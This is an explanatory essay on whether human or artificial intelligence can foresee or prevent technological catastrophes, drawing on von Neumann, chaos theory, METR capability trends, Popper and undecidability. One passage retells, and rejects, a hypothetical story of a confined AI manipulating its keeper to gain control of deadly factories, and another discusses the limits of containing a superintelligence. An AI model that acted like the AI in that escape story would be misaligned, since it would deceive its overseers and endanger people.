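# Whether intelligence, human or artificial, can foresee or prevent catastrophes from accelerating technology

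## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People disagree about whether the catastrophes that new technology might cause can be foreseen or prevented. Pessimists hold that fast-moving technologies produce side effects that reinforce one another until no mind can follow them, so some disasters will arrive unforeseen and unprevented, however intelligent the people or machines in charge. Optimists answer that greater intelligence, including artificial intelligence (AI), should help people and machines foresee more and react sooner. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early version of the pessimists' argument in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955.

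Few people were better placed to judge than von Neumann, who had helped to found game theory, had created a computer that played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial technology could grow without tearing societies apart because it always had more territory to spread into and larger political units to hold it. Faster transport and communications had mainly let people do bigger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. The size of the earth limits that kind of growth, and he thought the limit had nearly been reached. He saw the effect first in war, where he feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a conflict before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

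He then argued that banning the dangerous techniques would fail, because useful and harmful ones lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he noted that military secrecy kept the two apart for only perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also have to be permanent and worldwide, and any authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the international problem that made people want the ban. Abolishing war appealed to him more, but he noted that the revulsion against war after 1914–18 had faded within twenty years. He concluded that the only remaining remedy was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

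### How his own forecasts turned out

Von Neumann wrote mostly about the 25 years up to 1980, and sometimes about later years, so his essay is also a small test of what an exceptional mind can foresee.

He was wrong about energy. He thought reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States, and he expected engineers to find a more direct way to generate electricity than raising steam to turn a generator. He suggested that within a few decades people might pay no more for energy than for "the unmetered air", and that industry would then turn most of its coal and oil into chemicals instead of burning them. Seventy years later, electricity is not free, and nuclear plants produce roughly a tenth of the world's supply, still by raising steam.

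He was wrong about the weather too. He expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine in 1955. He thought people might weaken hurricanes and surges of polar air, and that a microscopic layer of coloured matter could melt the ice fields for about the price of a railway system. Cloud seeding, the rain-making technique he described, remains a modest and disputed practice, and nobody can divert a hurricane. He saw that the main difficulty was predicting an intervention's effects in detail, but he assumed atmospheric science would soon overcome it. In the following decade meteorologists encountered chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially.

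He was right about carbon dioxide, but he did not list the warming it causes among the dangers. He wrote that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The figure was probably too high for 1955, but the mechanism and direction were correct, and the planet is now more than two degrees Fahrenheit warmer than in the late nineteenth century. He cited the warming to show how little it takes to shift the climate, and so how feasible deliberate control would be, even though he estimated on the same page that another fifteen degrees would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica.

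He was right about one of the three, a process already under way, and wrong about the other two, which is a poor record. But these are only three forecasts by one man, chosen because they are easy to check, and he hedged all of them with "may" or "probably". He did better on automation, where he expected computing machines to spread into industrial control and economic planning. He thought it presumptuous to answer firmly the question that mattered most to him, whether the great powers would go to war before 1980. His record may show a pattern of understanding physical mechanisms well but misjudging what people would build with them, and by when.

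### The four steps

A bleaker argument than von Neumann's starts from the same acceleration. It has four steps:

1. Feedback in fast-moving technology amplifies small causes and side effects.
2. So nobody can foresee specific harms beyond a limited time.
3. Preventing a harm requires foreseeing it.
4. More intelligence cannot extend that time enough, and may shorten it by speeding up the technology.

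The conclusion is that there will be some catastrophes which nobody foresees and nobody prevents.

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input. It can amplify a change or dampen it. When a microphone is near its own loudspeaker, a faint hiss gets louder with each pass until it becomes a shriek. The governor on James Watt's steam engine, which von Neumann cited as an early case of automatic control, dampened changes in speed by cutting the steam when the engine ran too fast. Step 1 is therefore a claim about which kind of loop dominates, and the presence of feedback alone does not establish it.

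A side effect is any effect beyond the one intended, such as the drowsiness caused by a hay-fever pill. A complex system has many interacting parts, and you cannot work out how they behave together by studying each one alone. In motorway traffic, for example, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and a jam forms that moves backwards along the road even though every car is travelling forwards.

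Von Neumann would have accepted the first step and much of the second. He wrote that experience showed the political and social changes that follow new technology are "not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses about them are wrong. But he disagreed with step 3. His small, correct decisions are a way of living with what we cannot predict, and he ended by naming the qualities required as "patience, flexibility, intelligence". His premises therefore lead to the pessimists' conclusion only if someone also shows that day-to-day correction fails.

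The argument has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, no possible intelligence could foresee or prevent the harm, not even a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still bound by physical law. Proving this requires a limit that follows from physics, mathematics or logic. A record of human failures is not enough, because a better forecaster might have succeeded. In the weak form, no intelligence will in fact foresee or prevent the harm in time. This is a prediction about actual people, institutions and machines, so ordinary evidence can count for or against it. The weak form is also much easier to satisfy, because one catastrophe is enough to meet the claim of "some catastrophes".

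A little arithmetic shows how the steps lean on one another. Suppose a harm takes a time *g* to grow from its start to the point where it is a catastrophe. Let *d* be the response delay, the time between the start of the harm and the moment a correction takes effect. If *d* is shorter than *g*, people can wait for the harm to begin and still stop it, with no forecast at all. If *d* is longer, they need a warning that comes at least *d* − *g* before the start. Now let *h* be the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Foresight can save the situation only when

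*h* ≥ *d* − *g*.

A country that takes five years to pass and enforce a law needs three years' warning of a pollutant that does permanent damage within two. Step 1 is the claim that feedback makes *g* small, and step 2 is the claim that *h* is limited. Step 3 assumes that *d* exceeds *g*. Step 4 is the claim that a more intelligent agent cannot raise *h* or cut *d* by enough, and may shrink *g* further by making everything move faster. The inequality makes prevention look easier than it is, because it assumes that a working correction exists and that the people who could apply it are willing to. Von Neumann's pages on war are largely about cases where those people are unwilling.

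### Events, kinds of event, and what counts as a catastrophe

The horizon *h* depends on whether we want to foresee a particular event or a kind of event. Foreseeing a particular event means knowing roughly what will happen, where and when, while foreseeing a kind of event means knowing only that such events happen and how they come about. A fire brigade can't predict which house will burn next Tuesday, but it knows that kitchens catch fire, about how often, and what usually starts the fires. Knowledge of this general kind can reach decades ahead, even where predictions of particular events fail within days.

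Prevention, too, can target a single event or a kind of event. Putting out one fire does nothing about the next, while a building code that requires fire doors and smoke alarms prevents a great many disasters, though the people who wrote it never knew which ones. Step 3 looks quite plausible if "foreseeing it" means foreseeing the kind of harm, since it is hard to guard against something nobody has thought of, though perhaps not impossible, because spare capacity and general caution help against many things at once. If it means foreseeing the particular event, step 3 is false, because smoke alarms help prevent disasters that nobody foresaw individually. But step 2 is about specific harms, and the argument is invalid if it uses the narrow sense there and the broad one in step 3.

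A warning about AI can give a time window and a loose probability for a kind of disaster without predicting a particular event. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The magazine reported that so near a date is an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Nobody could use Christiano's warning to stop a given attack on a given day, though a government might use it to decide which systems to guard.

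Any threshold for "catastrophe" is somewhat arbitrary, but a workable one is a million deaths, or similarly severe damage that a society cannot repair within a generation. The harm has to come from a technology, which excludes asteroids and volcanoes. It can be deliberate, since von Neumann's chief fear was a war that people would start on purpose. A plane crash and a market crash that reverses within the hour both fall far below the threshold, but both can be evidence about how a larger failure would spread.

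### What "accelerating" means, and one measure of it

In the loose sense, a technology accelerates when each year adds more capability than the year before. Exponential growth meets this definition, because if capability follows *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*), with a constant doubling time *T*, the yearly gains keep increasing. In the strict sense, a technology accelerates only when *T* itself gets shorter. The difference matters because a shorter doubling time means more growth during the response delay. While a legislature spends two years on a law, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

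Those two doubling times are estimates for AI from METR, a research group in Berkeley. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR's fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The more recent figure of about four months, which would be acceleration in the strict sense, appears in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

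The newest points on the curve are very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. That is two doublings in six months, but METR's confidence interval for the later model ran from 5 to 66 hours. With GPT-5 fixed at three hours, the lower end implies a doubling every eight months and the upper end one every six weeks. By May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The long trend is more reliable than any single point on it. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time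 never moved by as much as 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A bigger weakness than noise is that METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can usually mark the answer. Most work is not like that, and METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research. He estimated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

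Part of that gap is an artefact of METR's human testers being new to each task. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for the full factor of ten, the benchmark is still three or four times too generous. The exact multiples deserve little trust, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's number and his benchmark figures are extrapolations from a general capability index.

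It is harder to tell whether AI performance on real work is at least improving as fast as performance on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. That is fast by the standards of most technologies, but Naam calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts.

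## Chaos theory and how far ahead anything can be predicted

Step 2 of the argument, that nobody can foresee specific harms beyond a limited time, conflicts with an old idea in physics. In his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything that exists, and could do the calculations. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". He thought astronomy offered a feeble idea of this intellect, and he expected human knowledge to keep approaching it but always remain infinitely far from it.

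Laplace's intellect needs the laws of nature, enough calculating power and an exact description of the present. Greater intelligence could plausibly supply the first two, but the description has to come from measurement, and every measurement has some error. In some systems a small error stays small, so an astronomer who misplaces Jupiter by a thousandth of a degree tonight will be only slightly wrong about its position next year. In many others small errors grow, and how fast they grow determines how far ahead anyone can predict.

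### How small errors grow

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a very simple system of this kind. His paper *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) uses three equations to describe a layer of fluid that turns over as it warms from below. The equations contain no randomness, yet almost all their solutions keep changing without ever repeating, and two solutions that start close together drift apart. To see why, Lorenz followed the successive peaks of one variable and noticed that each peak almost exactly determined the next. He then replaced that relationship with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1, which doubles any number below a half, and doubles any number above a half and subtracts the result from 2.

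If the rule is started at 0.1 and again at 0.101, the first sequence reaches 0.8 after nine steps and the second reaches 0.288. The gap between them doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.512. Someone who knew the starting number to only two decimal places could not usefully predict where the sequence would be by then, even though the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

Chaos needs both the doubling, which stretches the gap between the two sequences, and the subtraction, which folds the numbers back into a limited range. With doubling alone, the sequences would reach 51.2 and 51.712, and a forecaster who began 1% wrong would still be 1% wrong. The subtraction makes the error serious because, within the limited range, a gap of 0.5 is about as large as gaps usually get.

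Mathematicians measure the stretching with the Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, which is the average rate at which nearby states of a system move apart. If two states begin a small distance *δ* apart, then after a time *t* the distance is roughly *δ*e^(*λt*). A positive *λ* in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos. Now let *δ* be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the present and *Δ* the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is useful until *δ*e^(*λh*) = *Δ*, and taking logarithms gives

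*h* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

If *Δ* is the error that someone would make by guessing from long-run averages, *h* is the prediction horizon of the earlier inequality.

Suppose the error doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of the tolerable size. Then *λ* is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and ln 100 is about 4.6, so the forecast lasts about 13 days. Each hundredfold improvement in the instruments adds only another 13 days. A forecast for 90 days ahead would have to start with an error about 35 trillion times smaller than the tolerable one.

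Intelligence can reduce *δ*, but *λ* is a property of the system and varies enormously between systems. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so eclipses can still be predicted. Proving that a system is chaotic therefore does not show how far ahead it can be predicted. Lorenz (1975) noted that theory guarantees the predictability of the atmosphere will decay but does not give the rate. In 1963 he had thought it conceivable that the limit for predicting weather was "a few days or a few centuries".

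An intelligent forecaster can partly make up for poor instruments by working out which present states are consistent with past observations. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, showed that this has a limit. Even with a perfect model and an infinite record of past observations, each slightly noisy, a forecaster would find a set of present states that fit the record and could not tell from it which was the true one. The best possible forecast is then a spread of probabilities.

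### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, worked out how far ahead a game of pinball can be predicted. He reduced the table to three round disks in a triangle, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The ball travels between them without friction, and the player tries to keep it there for as many bounces as possible.

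Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from the centre. It strikes at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle *θ*, with *b* = *R* sin *θ*. If the aim is off by a small amount *ε*, then *θ* is off by *ε*/(*R* cos *θ*). The ball rebounds at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by twice that. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

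2*Lε*/(*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*)*ε* = 5*ε*,

because cos *θ* is never greater than 1. Every bounce therefore multiplies the error at least fivefold. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹² in twelve bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre may miss it altogether.

A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, would add only about nine bounces.

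Heninger claims that nobody could predict more than about 12 bounces even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to set the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. This claim is too strong, because the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. A rough calculation for an ordinary 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second puts the quantum limit at about 22 bounces. In practice, 12 may still be about right, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks consist of jostling atoms. With either figure, the limit is low and greater intelligence does not raise it.

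### When better data may not buy more time

In Lorenz's 1963 model, a forecaster who keeps shrinking the initial error can predict as far ahead as desired, although each improvement adds little time. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) suggested that the atmosphere may not allow this. He proposed that in some fluids two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, and that shrinking the initial error does not lengthen that time. With the numbers he chose, the limit was about an hour for single clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

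The difference comes from the number of scales. A cyclone contains clouds, the clouds contain eddies, and the eddies contain smaller eddies, and errors grow faster at each smaller scale. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) says Lorenz had this in mind when he asked in a 1972 talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the limit with a sum. Imagine that observers see the atmosphere perfectly, but the computer model divides it into boxes 10 km wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. Say its forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the worst error, but it leaves errors in the next size down, and if those grow twice as fast, the improvement buys only three and a half days. The next halving buys half of that again. With infinitely small boxes, the forecast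 lasts

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The total depends on how much faster errors grow at small scales, and Palmer's factor of a half is only an illustration. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the energy in eddies falls with their size as *k*^(−5/3), where *k* is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. Each halving of size then multiplies the error-growth time by about 0.63, and the total comes to 19 days. But if the energy falls as steeply as *k*^(−3), the small eddies are so weak that errors grow no faster in them than in large ones. Each halving of the boxes then adds another seven days, so the total has no limit.

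Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, found a finite limit on prediction with the shallower energy spectrum and none with the steeper. They were answering the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, that he had emphasised results with the shallow spectrum at the scale of cyclones, where theory and observation both favour the steep one. The real atmosphere roughly follows the steep spectrum at large scales and the shallow one below a few hundred kilometres, so a finite limit is plausible, though its exact value is uncertain.

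Palmer explains that deterministic equations can have such a limit because any error, however small, makes the forecast fail in about two weeks. Only perfect data and an infinitely powerful computer would give a perfect forecast forever. When he wrote in May 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the real equations of fluid motion, behave like this.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) were more cautious in *The real butterfly effect*. They judged from simulations and operational forecasts that the barrier exists for errors that are small compared with the weather but large compared with the tiniest eddies, which the stickiness of air smooths out. A being that could measure every cubic millimetre of the atmosphere might therefore get past the barrier, after which better measurements would again extend forecasts slowly, as in the 1963 model. The effect also comes and goes,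 and forecasters can often tell in advance when it will be strong by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points and seeing how quickly they spread.

The two-week figure has a weak basis. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace it to researchers' extrapolation from a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They call it a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* adds that the 1969 model is linear, unlike the chaotic 1963 model, and warns against taking either one alone as proof of a universal two-week limit.

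Operational forecasts provide better evidence. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 1980–81. Forecasts made one and two days ahead for the same date are two nearby states of the same model, and comparing such pairs at increasing lead times showed how fast they separated. The smallest difference he measured took about 3.5 days to double. From a curve fitted to the data, he estimated that very small errors would double in about 2.4 days, faster than the three to five days given by the cruder models of the 1960s. Larger errors grew more slowly and levelled off once the two forecasts were no more alike than forecasts for two random days, so the exponential formula describes only the early growth.

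Lorenz thought ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and on an optimistic reading of his results, skilful forecasts could eventually reach beyond two weeks. On a pessimistic reading, more realistic models would also show errors growing faster, as had already happened several times. He also doubted that halving the errors in observations would extend forecasts by the full time it takes errors to double, because a regular observing network was unlikely to track every squall line and dust whirl on the planet, and errors from these would affect the large-scale forecast within a day or so.

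Forecasters have not yet reached the limit that the butterfly effect sets on prediction. Durran and Weyn (2016) simulated thunderstorms and squall lines and found that slight errors in the large features far outweigh any errors in the very small ones. Measuring the large features more accurately should therefore still improve forecasts, and more intelligent forecasters could do better than today's. Researchers cannot use AI weather models to find the final limit because, as Palmer notes, these models fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors.

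### Superintelligence is not omniscience

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) applied chaos theory to AI. They defined a superintelligence as having unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. They argued that even this being could not make reliable long-range predictions about a chaotic system, because it could never measure the starting state perfectly. They also noted that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace while computing power has grown exponentially. They guessed that forecasting gets exponentially harder with each extra day, as the formula for *h* would suggest.

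AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform humans at almost everything. Most adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not beat them. Human chess can be improved on a lot, and computers have been stronger than the best human players since 1997. Pinball is too hard for anyone to plan much, although a machine might still win through faster reactions.

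The same page uses chaos to dismiss a story sometimes told about the dangers of AI. In the story, a confined AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events too intricate for humans to follow, which ends with the AI in control of factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some outcome along it would depend on a chaotic system. The limits on foresight therefore also restrict anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe through a long, delicate plan, but they do not restrict someone with a short, robust plan or prevent accidents.

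Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that much about a chaotic system remains predictable. Under Lorenz's rule for numbers between 0 and 1, slight uncertainty about the starting number makes the fiftieth number unpredictable, but for almost every starting point the numbers eventually spread evenly over the range, so about a tenth of them will lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz's 1975 paper extended this to changed conditions by distinguishing forecasts of a particular future state from forecasts of how the averages would shift if, for example, carbon dioxide doubled.

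When a system's averages are steady, people can also coarse-grain it, which means describing its large or slow features and leaving out the fast detail. The motion of the molecules in a car tyre becomes unpredictable within a tiny fraction of a second, but the tyre's pressure stays steady for hours. This helps when the aim is to prevent a kind of event. Engineers, for example, can design a sea wall from the statistics of storms without forecasting any particular storm.

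Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even statistical prediction fails. In non-stationary chaos, the averages themselves change unpredictably, as if a casino kept swapping its dice for differently loaded ones at unpredictable times, so that past throws were a poor guide to future ones. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into one of several different patterns depending on how it starts. It is as if the casino had several rooms, each with its own loaded dice, and gamblers could not tell which room they were about to enter. A few regularities sometimes remain even in these systems, such as how energy spreads across eddies of different sizes in a fluid. A superintelligence might find more of them, but it still could not predict the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

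Heninger and Johnson are less certain about how chaos limits predictions of people. AI Impacts puts the time scale of chaos in networks of neurons at typically less than a second, and infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. That might make people harder to manipulate. But commuters catch the same train every morning, so chaos in neurons does not make everything people do unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson say that how much it affects behaviour is an unsolved problem.

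### The reply that this proves too much

Critics reply that this argument isn't specific to machines, so it would rule out far-reaching plans by humans as well as by a superintelligence. The argument is that chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long, so nobody can plan very far ahead. Yet engineers put people on the Moon eight years after a president announced that they would.

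Heninger anticipated the objection in the case of pinball, where some players are much better than others. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and try to keep it away from the disks. Heninger thereby explains how skill and chaos can coexist, but also concedes most of the critics' point. If skill consists largely of finding predictable routes, a limit on predicting the chaotic part of the table does not limit the score. A better player may find ramps that nobody else has noticed, or may use methods from control theory to steer the chaotic motion itself with small, repeated corrections.

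The disagreement is then about how many useful patterns are left to find. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, someone would need to show that humans have already discovered most of the useful patterns in the world. Nobody has done this, and anyone who did would also have to accept that human science is nearly finished. Nor has anyone shown that many undiscovered patterns exist in the areas where catastrophes might start.

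The two sides partly agree. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability, and AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. The critics accept that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. Their reply works well against the claim that intelligence stops being useful. It is less effective against the pessimists' conclusion, which concerns only some catastrophes and holds if even one disaster includes a chaotic phase that nobody can find a way around.

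### Is technological change chaotic?

Chaos theory supports step 2 only if technological change is chaotic in the way these physical models are, and nobody has shown that it is. Lorenz's 1963 proof shows how much one would have to establish. He assumed a system with a finite number of variables that follow fixed laws and stay within bounds. Such a system must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then repeat its history. So if it never settles into a repeating pattern, nearby states must move apart.

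Lorenz was not certain that even the atmosphere met his conditions, partly because it has been observed for only a limited time. He suggested that, as a last resort, meteorologists could wait for two almost identical weather patterns and see whether they led to different weather. Nobody can run that test on technology, because the world never comes close to repeating its technological state. Inventions also add new variables, such as the number of transistors, which an economist in 1900 could not have included in a model however good the data. Lorenz's proof does not show that technological change is as hard to predict as the weather, though it may well be as hard or harder.

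Step 1 does not fill the gap, because chaos requires more than amplifying feedback. When a quantity simply keeps doubling, a forecast that starts 1% off stays 1% off. The forecast fails if it gets the doubling time wrong. AI capabilities, for example, grow elevenfold in two years at one estimated rate and 64-fold at another. Such an error can be as serious as one caused by chaos, but more evidence about the trend can reduce it, and it does not imply a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can predict.

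AI Impacts acknowledges that little has been proved about chaos outside physics. It thinks that markets probably involve some chaos and that many other systems with many interacting parts look unpredictable, but it says that chaos in them is hard to prove. It suggests that markets are better described as anti-inductive, meaning that traders who spot a pattern act on it until it disappears. More precise measurement would not remove that kind of unpredictability.

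Even if technological change were proved to be chaotic, step 2 would still need a figure for how fast forecast errors grow. Suppose errors in forecasts about a technology start at a hundredth of the tolerable size and double every two years. The horizon would be about 13 years, more than enough for the country in the earlier example, which needed three years' warning to stop a pollutant. If the errors doubled every two months, the horizon would be about 13 months, and the warning would come too late. Nobody has a tested set of equations for technological change from which to calculate which doubling time is closer to the truth.

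## Limits on prediction that perfect measurement would not remove

Chaos limits prediction because forecasters cannot measure the present exactly. Other arguments, if sound, show that prediction would have limits even with exact measurements. The philosopher Karl Popper gave one in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against theories, such as Marx's, that history follows laws people can use to predict its next stages.

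### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He found the second premise convincing because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's preface, gives the example of the internet, which would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 if anyone had understood then how it would work.

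Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and he published a more formal argument in a 1982 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict its own future knowledge. Roughly, a machine that could state its next discovery in advance would already have made it. In *The Open Universe*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith called this reasonable. His own reason for rejecting Laplace's all-knowing intellect was that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

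*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, argues that the second premise is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's logic does not prove that any discoveries remain to be made. The article still predicts more discoveries based on past evidence, and that is enough here, since nobody in this debate expects invention to stop.

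The argument applies less clearly to harms. Popper himself limited it to predictions that the growth of knowledge might upset, and he accepted conditional ones, such as an economist's prediction that price controls during a shortage will create a black market. Foreseeing a harm also takes less knowledge than building the thing that causes it. People predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make it. A bank can expect thieves to find a way into today's safe someday, and plan for that, without knowing how they will get in.

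Most harms also come after the invention that causes them. Once a chemical is on sale, its formula is no longer future knowledge, and anyone can study what it does. The country in the earlier example needed three years' warning of a pollutant. If factories make the chemical for ten years before the damage starts, scientists have seven years to discover the danger in time.

Popper's argument is stronger when harm follows within days, as it might if someone published a simple recipe for a weapon. It also applies when people discover the danger only later. Doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, but no one reported a cancer caused by them until 1902. The argument provides no way to calculate how long such a gap will last, or therefore how far ahead prediction is possible.

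Future knowledge also includes remedies, so a forecast made without it can be too pessimistic. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

Popper recommended that governments deal with unpredictability through what he called piecemeal social engineering, pursuing one specific goal at a time so that they could see and correct any unintended effects. Like von Neumann, he accepted much of step 2 of the pessimists' argument but rejected step 3, the claim that preventing a harm requires foreseeing it.

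### Questions that no program can always answer

Computer scientists have proved stricter limits. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in finite time for every possible input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing studied it in the 1930s.

Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, would eventually stop. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would therefore stop if and only if it ran forever.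 That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that the same problem arises in simple mechanics. A particle moving in a three-dimensional landscape of forces can be equivalent to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The decimal digits of a position can serve as the tape. Stretching 0.372… tenfold gives 3.72…, which shifts the digits one place, just as the machine would move one place along its tape. Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region can then depend on whether a program will ever stop. Moore concluded that virtually any question about the long-term motion of such a system is undecidable, even for someone who knows the starting conditions exactly.

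This is a problem for Laplace's intellect but hardly for an engineer, because the endless tape needs endless digits. If a position in metres means nothing beyond the tenth decimal place, about the width of an atom, each coordinate holds only about ten symbols. The system is then a finite machine, and every question about it is decidable, though some may take impractically long to answer. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) limits the claim to "certain theoretical systems". Mathematicians have since extended the idea to fluids, as UPC's *Fluids such as water, air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories* describes, but a real fluid is made of molecules and cannot store endless digits either.

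*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety. The proof starts with any program *T* and input *I*, and assumes that running *T* on *I* in isolation harms nobody. A second program runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The second program is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*. A checker that could tell whether any given program is harmful would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, including one used by a superintelligence.

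But the proof only rules out a checker that is right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. The requirement to let it run whenever it would do no harm makes this impossible. A more cautious checker could classify programs as safe, harmful or unknown, and allow only those it had proved safe. It would also block some harmless programs, which may mean losing useful work but would not be a catastrophe.

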